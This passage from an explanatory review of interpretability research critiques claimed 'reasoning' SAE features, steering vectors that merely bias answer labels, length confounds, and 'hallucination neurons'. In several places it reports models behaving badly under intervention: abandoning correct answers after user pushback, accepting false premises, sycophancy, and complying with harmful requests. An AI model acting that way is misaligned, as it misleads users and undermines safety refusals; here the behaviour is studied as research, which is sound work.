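Features that didn't respond to inserted tokens might still respond to a style or a sentence pattern. To test this, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It received a feature's most activating tokens and texts, and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- false positives, which fit the proposed pattern but contain no reasoning
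- false negatives, which restate the reasoning in different words

Ma and colleagues ran each text through the model that contained the feature. A text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation was above 50% of its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

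Feature 4010 of Gemma-3-4B, at layer 22, was one of the candidates. It was strongly active on a chain of thought about a girl named Olivia, who has 7 marbles and finds 2 more. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", particularly the word "I" within it. These are three of the texts:

| Text | Is it reasoning? | Feature 4010 |
|---|---|---|
| "I need to consider the number of marbles Olivia initially possesses" and so on | Yes | Active |
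| "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." | No | Active |
| "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", followed by adding 2 to get 9 | Yes | Inactive |

According to Gemini, the feature's activation was about 677 whether "First, I need to" introduced a plan for solving a problem or a household chore. The feature is inactive on the paraphrase, even though the paraphrase contains the same sum and the answer. "Active on 'First, I need to'" is therefore a much better name for this feature than any name containing "reasoning".

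Ma and colleagues used this search to test 248 context-dependent features from the main configurations, and none met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 117 features from the three additional models met the criteria either. Many features activated on stock phrases like "Let's break down", while others activated on formal writing or technical vocabulary.

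Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B along its three top-ranked features for mathematics, adding twice each feature's maximum activation:

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these "minimal changes", which doesn't fit a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25%, and a score of 13.6% suggests that steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer. The results show that these three features don't improve reasoning when turned up this far. The results reveal little about what the features normally do, and Ma and colleagues don't rely on these results. Removing the features and checking whether accuracy fell would have been more informative.

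### Why an SAE might prefer a stock phrase

Why would contrast searches keep finding stock phrases? Ma and colleagues suggest that the penalty on feature values in SAE training encourages it. Their theorem covers a simplified case in which every relevant direction already has its own feature, at right angles to the others. Each direction then has a separate cost, the squared error plus the penalty:

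cost = (x − z)² + λ|z|

Here x is how far the activation lies along the direction, z is the value the SAE assigns to the feature, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a passage of reasoning contributes 10 along a single direction for "wait", and its phrasing, the order of its steps and its level of detail contribute 1 along each of 100 other directions. The two parts have the same sum of squares, since 10² = 100 and 100 × 1² = 100. Let λ be 3.

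Leaving out "wait" gives a loss of 10² = 100, while using its full value gives 3 × 10 = 30. The loss is lowest, at 27.75, when the value is 8.5, so the SAE keeps most of this repeated cue. For each of the 100 small contributions, leaving it out gives a loss of 1 and using its full value gives 3. No value in between gives a loss below 1, so the SAE sets all 100 to zero and loses everything spread over the other directions.

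In the theorem itself, the small contributions are random, so a few are large enough to survive. With the numbers above, at most 17% of the spread-out part survives on average. Spreading the same total over 400 directions instead of 100 lowers this limit to 0.3%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that the surviving direction has to be a word. In the theorem, that direction is whatever stays the same across passages of reasoning. If a model had one direction that was always present when it reasoned, however the reasoning was worded, the SAE would keep that direction for the same reason it keeps "wait". The part the SAE discards represents differences between ways of expressing the same reasoning, and a feature that meets the third criterion shouldn't respond to those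 differences anyway. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would favor a stock phrase if nothing else about reasoning stays constant. The experiments have to test whether anything else does, and Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as a motivation for them.

### Could any feature have passed?

The test rejected everything, so it may have been too hard, but most features didn't fail narrowly. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three of each to work, so a feature that handled 94% of them correctly could still have failed. The appendix gives search times for 153 features. For 31% of them, the first round was enough, meaning that at least three of the first five texts of each kind worked. Another 44% took two rounds.

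The texts are a bigger concern, because Gemini both wrote them and gave the verdict. In one of its false positives, someone assembling a bookshelf says "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece" and decides to look for pre-drilled holes near the edge. Ma and colleagues' method counts this as text without reasoning, but many people would call it practical reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One original text works out how to answer a question about AI ethics, beginning with the data used to train AI. The paraphrase only asserts that ethical risks are "most prominent in the data collection phase". A feature for planning an answer should be active on the original and inactive on the paraphrase, but the test would fail a feature that behaved this way.

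The marbles example and others like it don't have these problems, so bad counterexamples probably don't explain all 248 failures. The study would be more convincing with a positive control, a component that should pass if the test works, but Ma and colleagues report none. Suppose the search rejected every false reasoning feature but also 95% of genuine ones. If 10 of the 248 features were genuine, the chance that none of them passed would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without a control, we can't tell whether the search rejects genuine features at anything like that rate.

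A researcher could train a probe as a reasonable control, using a crossed design in which reasoning and non-reasoning texts each come with and without stock phrases. Gemini could then try to refute the probe in the same way. If it refuted the probe less often than the SAE features, we would know that the criteria can be met. A feature for a concrete concept, such as a famous bridge, would be an easier control. If Gemini could refute that too, the search would be too aggressive.

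The 64-token limit may also have affected which candidates made the list. That is about three sentences, enough for a phrase like "First, I need to" but with little room for an argument that develops, fails and starts again.

Reading reasoning also differs from doing it. All of these tests feed finished text to the model and check which features activate. When a model multiplies two numbers and writes only the answer, the text contains no reasoning, although the model had to work the answer out. A feature involved in that work could be inactive when the model reads someone else's chain of thought. The name "deception feature" has the same ambiguity. Ma and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the claim that these features recognize reasoning than against the claim that they help produce it.

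### Reasoning spread over many features

A fair test of single features could still miss reasoning if the model spreads it over many of them. Ma and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that some features may mix a stock phrase with some aspect of reasoning. Their result counts against calling one feature "the reasoning feature", but it isn't evidence against finding reasoning in a set of features.

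Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, give some evidence about sets of features. Their SAE describes a whole step of a solution, and its decoder also receives the earlier steps, so the features only need to capture what the new step adds. They trained probes on all the features together to predict whether a step was correct. On GSM8K, accuracy was 80.6% for the better of two versions, 74.4% for an ordinary SAE that works token by token, and 70.5% for a naive baseline. On the harder MATH-500, the ordinary SAE did slightly better, with 86.9% against 86.2%. So a combination of features can predict correctness even when the features describe single tokens.

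But this doesn't yet justify calling the combination a representation of correct reasoning. The same step-level features predicted a step's length to within about two tokens, while the naive baseline was off by about 28. If wrong steps tend to be longer or shorter than right ones, the correctness probe could be using length. Testing a probe given only the length would help settle this. Yang and colleagues also built their encoder by further training a small language model, so its features may describe solutions well without being components of the model that wrote them.

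Wang and colleagues, whose two sentences opened this section, addressed Ma and colleagues' challenge more directly. They trained SAEs on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens because they expected individual words to matter less in a longer stretch of text. They looked for one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning: explaining a cause, planning, backtracking, working from an assumption and generalizing from examples. They fixed the features and their detection thresholds before testing them on rewritten passages, some of which kept the reasoning without the telltale words and others of which kept such words without the reasoning.

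For backtracking, the feature from one chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of the passages without telltale words, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. This suggests that some features can at least partly pass the kind of test that all of Ma and colleagues' candidates failed, and that those failures may be related to describing text one token at a time.

The comparison slightly favored the chunk-level features, though. When Wang and colleagues had the passages rewritten, they removed the words that had most strongly activated the two token-level SAEs and added such words to the passages without reasoning. They did not design a similar test for the weaknesses of the chunk-level features. A search like Gemini's might find that these features also activate on, for example, stories about blocked roads and canceled plans in which nobody reconsiders anything.

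Their summary score averages the share of passages detected without telltale words and the share correctly rejected when only those words remain. A feature that is never active scores 50%, because it gets 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. The token-level SAEs scored below that, at 46.6% and 25.9%. Three versions of a chunk-level SAE that also had to predict the neighboring chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. That is a real improvement, but calling a component with such a score a "backtracking feature" would still overstate what it detects. "Often active on passages where a plan changes" would be a safer description.

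Nobody seems to have tested Galichin and colleagues' 46 features this way. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE at the same layer, where 59% to 77% of their candidates responded to inserted tokens and none of the 40 others they examined passed. But they chose those candidates by contrast with ordinary text, and don't report how many of the 46 were among them. Feature 61104 would be a good first choice because it raised accuracy without lengthening the chain of thought. A researcher could rewrite chains of thought to keep the doubt and self-correction but remove the ten words, check the rewrites by hand, and then insert the ten words into passages that contain no doubt. If the feature activated on the doubt rather than the words, its name would have better support than that of any feature Ma and colleagues tested.

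## Testing what an intervention changes: answer bias, length and side effects

Researchers can learn more about a component by changing it and checking whether a score moves, but even a large, repeatable change in the score has several possible explanations.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a case where steering seemed to repair a model. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters, to label a premise and a hypothesis as "entailment" or "contradiction".

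| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob | Bob is a friend of Alice | Entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Charlie | Alice is taller than Charlie | Entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob | Alice is married to Alice | Contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob, and Bob is next to Charlie | Alice is next to Charlie | Contradiction | 0% |

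The model answered "entailment" to nearly everything. (The last row is debatable, since three people at a round table all sit next to each other, but the test allows only two answers.)

Yuan and Vlachos deliberately switched a steering vector on only for contradiction cases. The model got all of these cases right and made no new mistakes on the other rules, but a vector that just made it answer "contradiction" would have produced the same result.

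They then left the vector on for 500 cases from the two entailment rules. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction".

### Why the vector contains the answer

The vector was the difference of means between successes and failures at layer 13 of 16. According to the paper's appendix, each group had 100 contradiction cases. The model never solved these without worked examples, so the successes came from prompts that included them.

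On such cases, a right answer is always "contradiction" and a wrong one is always "entailment". If an activation is roughly the sum of a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer the model is about to give, then

v ≈ (conflict noticed − conflict missed) + ("contradiction" − "entailment")

Averaging over more cases doesn't remove the second bracket, because the two differences occur together in every case. Jayabahu's truth probes had the same problem in conversations with allies, where the true answer was always the requested one.

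Entailment cases could separate the two, because the right answer there is "entailment". If both groups had equal numbers of each kind of case, the two answers would be equally common in both, and the second bracket would cancel. Yuan and Vlachos suggest this, but it requires entailment cases that the model gets wrong, and there were only about 30 of those among 11,427.

One part of the paper describes the groups differently, with successes that are almost all entailment cases and failures that are almost all contradiction cases. The model would then have answered "entailment" in almost every case in both groups, and this derivation wouldn't work, so the behavioral tests are better evidence than the algebra.

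### Steering where the model already succeeds

Yuan and Vlachos turn their check into a four-step test, which they call Cross-Rule Transfer:

1. Find related rules on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%.
2. Steer on every case from those rules, without using the right answers to decide when to steer.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, and count how many errors consist of the answer that the vector favors.
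4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the vector as a general repair of the model's reasoning. If it falls and most errors are the favored answer, classify the vector as a label override.

The related rules need to have the same possible answers. A trivia quiz would not have exposed this vector, because "contradiction" is never a possible answer there.

Steering raised Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct's score on the entailment rules from 45.2% to 74.2%. The steering vector pushed the model toward answering "entailment", which is the right answer to every question in that set, so the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning.

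The fourth step is too easy to pass. A vector that does nothing would pass, and so would one that pushed the model toward "contradiction" only when a name appears twice in the hypothesis, as in "Alice is married to Alice". A pass rules out a general push toward one answer, but it doesn't show that the vector repaired the model.

### Comparing steering with a bonus for one answer

A more direct comparison uses logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Suppose "entailment" has a logit of 5 and "contradiction" a logit of 3. Considering only these two answers, the probability of "contradiction" is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. Adding 3 to its logit raises the probability to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The same addition changes the answer to "contradiction" whenever the logit for "entailment" was higher by less than 3, whatever the question.

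Yuan and Vlachos chose a bonus of 3 to match the shift that steering caused, and compared the two methods on three other reasoning tests of 100 questions each. The two methods had identical accuracy on all three. On CLUTRR, steering changed every answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but accuracy stayed at 50%, so a table of accuracy scores would show no effect.

Identical accuracy is weak evidence, since any two methods that always give the same answer will get the same score. The timing of the intervention is more informative. The model wrote its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only at the label recovered all the contradiction cases, while steering only during the reasoning recovered none.

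Random vectors of the same size didn't change the answers, so this vector would have passed the usual random control.

Two important limits of the study are that its main result comes from a single model with a billion parameters and that Yuan and Vlachos did not measure how closely their vector aligns with the directions that produce the two answer words. Steering with a vector from MNLI, whose premises and hypotheses are more natural, also cut accuracy to 35.4% on cases the model had handled well, which somewhat strengthens the main result.

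Their results for different steering strengths also conflict. They report in the text that no strength fixed the contradiction cases without hurting accuracy on the entailment cases. But in one table, accuracy is 69.6% without steering, 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used for the main result. In an appendix, they describe the 100% figures as results on contradiction cases, but the unsteered model got none of those right, so the 69.6% must include entailment cases. If the other figures do too, weaker steering got every case right and 1.5 was too strong.

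Even that wouldn't prove a repair, because the model may have favored "entailment" less strongly on contradiction cases. A bonus of the right size could then also have separated the two kinds of case. If so, the model already had useful information, and the vector only corrected its preference for one answer. To find out, someone would have to compare steering with a direct bonus at every strength and report accuracy separately for each kind of case.

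A bias toward particular words can also improve an entire answer if it affects the first word. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a last-layer vector, trained to improve reasoning, that mostly made openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the answers with those words recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. The model may have reasoned better after such an opening, but "vector that makes answers start with 'Step'" is still a more informative name than "reasoning vector", because readers can infer from it that a prompt could achieve much of the same gain.

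### When the answer options change letters

On multiple-choice questions, the word an intervention favors may be just an answer letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using NormBank, a collection of social situations in which some behavior is taboo, normal or expected. They computed steering vectors from prompts where A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, then changed what the letters meant without recomputing the vectors.

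A vector that pushes from "taboo" toward "expected" should favor whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it works on the meanings, but should keep favoring C over A if it works on the letters. The table shows how far steering moved the model toward the target, measured in log probability, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same size.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the meanings |
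|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The effect on the old letters stayed large throughout, while the effect on the meanings shrank and sometimes reversed. In the last two rows, where no meaning keeps its letter, steering moved the models slightly away from the intended meaning.

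Gao and colleagues then split each vector into two perpendicular parts, one of which lay along directions that affect the choice of letter. That part contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect, while the other part retained 1.0%. Removing the letter part did not make the vector work better on the answers' meanings, so researchers can't assume that the vector also contains a clean "social norms direction".

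The result varied by model and dataset. One of the four models, Qwen, favored the meanings in a fuller version of the test that also varied the order of the options. On another dataset, where the labels were "bad", "ok" and "good", the average effect across models followed the meanings under all five relabelings. The test is worth running because the outcome is hard to predict.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss a real effect. Gao and colleagues applied a published sycophancy vector to two Llama-2 models. The vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but raised the sycophancy of open-ended answers by 1.11. The scales differ, so only the signs are comparable. Someone who relied on multiple choice would have concluded that the vector failed.

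Sometimes a model scores badly because the scoring program can't read its answer. Yuan and Vlachos found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B scored 0% on CLUTRR before steering and 100% afterwards. The unsteered model mostly produced loops or unrelated text, and searching that text for either label, in any format, raised its score only to 12%. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forced the model to output a label that happened to be right. That explanation seems incomplete, because the steered answers included both labels, and forcing the same label every time would not have given 100%. The vector may have stopped the loops, allowing the model to use an ability it already had. A name like "answer-format direction" would fit this second explanation, but "reasoning repair" would not.

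### Gains that come with longer answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering along a "reasoning direction" raises accuracy on 1,000 questions from 60% to 66%. The average answer also grows from 200 tokens to 320. When the unsteered model writes answers of 320 tokens, it scores 65%. Longer answers could therefore account for 5 of the 6 points, leaving

66% − 65% = 1 point

This remainder is very uncertain. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, its standard error is

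√(0.66 × 0.34/1000 + 0.65 × 0.35/1000) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.2 to 5.2 points, so steering may add nothing beyond length, or it may account for most of the gain. The interval would need about 17,000 questions to exclude zero.

Using the same questions for both conditions reduces the uncertainty, because only questions where the results differ contribute to it. Suppose the steered model gets 85 questions right that the long unsteered answers get wrong, and the reverse happens on 75. The difference is still 1 point, but the standard error falls to about √160/1000, or 1.3 points. The interval, −1.5 to 3.5, still includes zero.

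A fair set of longer unsteered answers is hard to get. Choosing naturally long answers is misleading because models write more when they are struggling. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B, which largely vanished when they compared answers that followed the same plan. Comparing answers to the same question is better. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that length makes little difference on questions that are very easy or very hard for a model, so most of the useful information comes from questions it gets right only some of the time.

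Imposing the same token limit on both conditions could also make a component that encourages careful reasoning look harmful. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model scored 87.0% when it answered directly within 256 tokens, and 56.0% when it had 256 tokens for reasoning and another 256 for its answer. The second condition left room for an answer, but the shortened reasoning was too poor to help.

Failed answers can also distort the averages. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) warns that steering toward longer answers can cause more failures and that failed answers can be disproportionately long, so it leaves them out when measuring length and reports the failure rate separately. Researchers can also deal with length earlier, when choosing the contrast set. To build a vector for fast or slow thinking, *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) cut each slow-thinking example to about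 the same length as the fast-thinking one.

### When longer working is part of the effect

Someone defending the name "reasoning direction" could object that the comparison removes the effect it should measure. If steering makes the model check its arithmetic, the checks make the answer longer and more accurate. Unsteered answers of 320 tokens may score 65% because they also contain checks. The remaining 1 point would then mean that steering does little better than ordinary checking, but the original claim was that steering causes checking.

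Some evidence supports this objection. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a direction that controls how many tokens a model spends on reasoning. Steering against it shortened the reasoning and reduced accuracy. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering toward confidence shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0% and slightly lowered accuracy, while steering away from it made models propose more answers before stopping. A more confident model should stop sooner, so matching the lengths would remove part of the effect expected from confidence.

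Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), gentle steering lengthened or shortened the reasoning but changed accuracy by only about 1%. With strong steering, models repeated steps without making progress. "Length direction" would be a good name for that component.

Wang and Reid tried to separate the amount of text from what the text does. They sampled many answers from 25 models and compared pairs of answers to the same question that followed the same plan, where one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the longer answers were 0.5 points less accurate on average for 13 independently trained reasoning models, but 1.9 points more accurate for five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models.

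They also labeled what the extra text did. Checking distinguished the pairs where the longer answer won from those where it lost, most clearly in the DeepSeek models, but restating or elaborating on a step did not.

In another experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models short written solutions padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Solutions of roughly similar length with real elaboration scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded ones. They write in their abstract that filler recovers none of the benefit, which slightly overstates the result because padding raised accuracy by as much as 4.9 points, but the difference between filler and real elaboration is clear.

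These results partly support the objection, because they suggest that useful extra text helps by adding checks. But the objection doesn't apply to every long answer, since restating a step adds length without improving accuracy. The same-plan comparison also controls for too much. If a model thinks for longer and finds a better plan, the comparison excludes that pair of answers because their plans differ. The near-zero average therefore doesn't show that longer thinking is useless.

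In the invented example, the researcher should report both the 6-point gain and the 1 point that remains after matching length, then examine the extra 120 tokens. The researcher could delete the checks from the steered answers, replace them with filler and let the model finish again. If the gain disappears, the checks were probably responsible, which would give some support to a name like "checking direction". If the gain remains, the steering probably works in some other way.

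*ChainSearch* (2026) shows why accuracy alone isn't enough to judge an intervention. It steered a model along "reasoning correctness" directions on 256 artificial search problems and recorded accuracy, answer length, backtracking and whether the scoring program could read the result. The effects varied with the method and the place of intervention, and they showed no common pattern of better reasoning.

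### Side effects on other behaviors

Steering can also change behaviors that nobody meant to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark formerly called SteeringControl, applied five steering methods to three models and measured the effects on 18 datasets. They summarize side effects in a quantity called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on non-target datasets)

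Squaring prevents increases and decreases from canceling. If steering raises one score by 10 points and lowers another by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10 points.

The largest side effects were on social behaviors, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgments. Some social behaviors worsened by as much as 76%, though typical changes were much smaller. Average entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% for the other two models. On reasoning tests it stayed below 2%, so a researcher who checked only reasoning would have found almost no side effects from steering.

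Steering vectors meant to reduce hallucination also shifted political answers, by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right depending on the model. Because the direction varied between models, the shift probably came from something extra in each vector rather than from hallucinating less. These side effects appeared even though the standard procedure rejected any steering that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

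A side effect is evidence against a name when we wouldn't expect it from the definition of the named behavior. For example, making a model more honest should probably make it flatter people less, but we would expect that from a good definition of honesty, so it isn't evidence against the name.

A vector computed as the difference between two groups' mean activations often mixes several concepts, so one name can cover several effects. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite a "happiness" vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, and a "gender bias awareness" feature that worsened age bias. To separate such mixtures, they match activations from the two groups, subtract them pair by pair and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. A vector for "unsafe" text included components for rejecting requests, and removing those components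 changed the model's behavior selectively.

Even a fairly pure vector may not work reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) covers 36 behaviors and notes that vectors with a positive average effect can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. Steering was more reliable when the differences between pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before steering.

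Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that how far apart the positive and negative examples were did not predict steering success across 50 behaviors (r = −0.045). This doesn't necessarily conflict with Braun's result, because the two examples in every pair can be far apart even if the differences between them point in unrelated directions.

Bas and Novak also found that steering often damaged the answers. Judges rated the relevance of steered answers at 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were prompted instead. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. These averages seem to include overly strong steering, so careful tuning would probably do better. But the damage can affect the target score. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points relative to prompting, and answers that don't address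 the question may easily look like hallucinations.

A vector can also lose its effect in a new task. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short general questions, then used them for summaries and emails. Many of the vectors had much weaker effects there, although the one for "tweet style" had a stronger effect. The two settings used different judges and scales, which may explain some of the differences. Even so, "second-person direction" would be too broad a name for a vector that works on short questions but mostly fails in longer writing.

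### The order of the controls

The cheap controls should come first, since they can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

| Control | What to run | What to conclude if the name fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random direction of equal size | Several random directions at the same layer and strength | If they have a similar effect, the gain comes from disturbing the model, and no behavioral name fits |
| 2. Output bias | Steering on questions where the favored answer is wrong, and a direct bonus for that answer | If accuracy collapses, or the bonus works equally well, name the answer, as in "direction that favors 'contradiction'" |
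| 3. Matched length | Unsteered answers of similar length to the same questions, with failures counted separately | If the gain disappears and the extra text does nothing that the name describes, call it a length direction |
| 4. Matched format | New option letters, open-ended answers and a scoring program that accepts several formats | If the effect depends on the letters or layout, include them in the name |
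| 5. Unrelated behaviors | A list of tests chosen in advance, including social behaviors as well as reasoning | If unexpected changes are large, narrow the name or report them with it |

The steering strength should stay the same throughout. Otherwise, a researcher could report the gain from strong steering and the side effects from weak steering, although no single setting produces both. Researchers should also run the last three controls on the random directions, because steering in a random direction can change answer length, format or political opinions.

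## Testing a name against its rivals: hallucination neurons

When a language model doesn't know an answer, it often makes up a plausible but false one, which researchers call hallucination. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucination, and named them hallucination-associated neurons, or H-neurons. (This is a different group from the Gao and colleagues who changed the meanings of answer letters.) The paper also proposed that these neurons drive something broader, which it called over-compliance. Within a year, three other groups had tested the same kind of neuron.

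### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues asked six models questions from TriviaQA, ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out those with "I don't know" responses. GPT-4o marked the tokens containing the actual answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris."

They then measured each neuron's contribution. A neuron adds a vector to its layer's output, and the measure, called CETT, compares the two lengths:

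CETT = length of the neuron's vector / length of the layer's output

Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4), which has length 5, and one neuron contributes (0, 1). That neuron's CETT is 1/5 = 0.2. Gao and colleagues describe CETT as a fraction of the information flow, but the values can add up to more than 1 because neurons' contributions can partly cancel. If the layer had two neurons, contributing (6, 0) and (−3, 4), their values would be 1.2 and 1. CETT also ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes toward a false answer can have the same value as one that pushes against it.

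Next came a classifier, which had to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else: the answer tokens of true answers, and the remaining tokens of both. Training minimized

prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + |θ₃| + …)

where each θ is the weight of one neuron and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is called an L1 penalty. As with the penalty in SAE training, most weights come out as exactly zero. The H-neurons are those with positive weights, meaning that a larger contribution makes the classifier more likely to predict a false answer. (One equation in the paper has the labels reversed, but the text and the code that Gao and colleagues released agree on this version.)

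They chose λ to maximize the sum of the classifier's accuracy on new examples and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons switched off. The second term keeps out neurons that the model needs for recalling facts. But because the neurons were selected partly to preserve TriviaQA performance, finding that it stays intact when the H-neurons are switched off is not independent evidence that they are specific to hallucination.

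### What the neurons predict

The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifiers labeled correctly, first with random neurons and then with the same number of H-neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 → 78.4 | 80.9 → 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1 → 81.0 | 57.4 → 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 → 76.9 | 56.9 → 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 → 83.6 | 58.2 → 95.9 |
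| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 → 70.1 | 50.6 → 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 → 82.7 | 69.6 → 96.7 |

H-neurons also did better on two other sets of questions, one general and one biomedical. Overall they did better than random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that they predict errors. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Its H-neurons did worse than random ones there, and worse than guessing if the two classes were of equal size. Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that H-neurons did better in every model and setting. Llama also had only about nine H-neurons, or 0.02 per thousand neurons.

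Unlike the other tests, the one on invented entities uses questions that nobody can answer correctly, so a good response presumably has to say that the thing is unknown. This matters for the name because the classifier can then succeed by telling an answer from a refusal, which may be easy. Random neurons reached 80.9% on this test in Mistral-7B.

TriviaQA has a different confound. Gao and colleagues kept only questions whose ten answers were all right or all wrong, so no question provided both a true and a false example. The questions the model got wrong are probably about more obscure people and events. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would therefore predict false answers, as would SAE features for known and unknown entities. A better contrast set would include questions that a model gets right about half the time, with both true and false answers to each.

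### From hallucination to over-compliance

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and ran four tests, each scored as a "compliance rate":

- how often the model accepts a false premise, for example by describing a cat's feathers
- how often it adopts a false claim from a passage in the prompt
- how often it drops a correct answer for a wrong one after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
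- how often it gives harmful help that it should have refused

All four rates generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. On average, they rose about 3.0 points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so raising the factor from 0 to 3 added roughly 7 to 9 points. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

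This is better support than most behavioral names have, because the four tests look quite different and none of them was used to find the neurons. Damage to the model could explain some of the results, since a damaged model might miss a false premise or abandon a right answer. But damage doesn't easily explain the second test, where the model has to follow the passage and pick the option that matches it.

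That second test, however, comes from a benchmark that treats the same behavior as a success. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models stay faithful to the text they are given, and calls a departure from it "faithfulness hallucination". *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests that includes FaithEval, gives the example of a passage stating that wood is magnetic. A model that goes along with the passage gets the point. By the benchmark's own definition, then, amplifying the hallucination neurons made models hallucinate less. Gao and colleagues can reasonably interpret the score the other way, because many users would want a model to object. But the score fits "over-compliance" and "faithfulness to the prompt" equally well.

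They also report no intervention on random neurons, although they used random neurons as a baseline for detection, so we don't know how much of the 7 to 9 points would have come from amplifying random neurons. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a related study of invented references, includes this control, switching off equally many random neurons in five trials. It also checked that the output remained in a valid format, which it did at least 97% of the time.

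A name like this also doesn't indicate the direction of the effect. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), doubling the activations of ten "sycophancy neurons" in Qwen3-4B made the model correct false premises in 72% of 50 new prompts, up from 44%. Most people would have expected the doubling to increase sycophancy.

### Rivals to "over-compliance"

The name "over-compliance" again comes from scores, though from four of them. Every test covered only cases where giving in is wrong. If the neurons govern compliance, we would expect amplifying them to also make a model follow harmless instructions more closely, such as a request for exactly three sentences, but none of the tests checked this.

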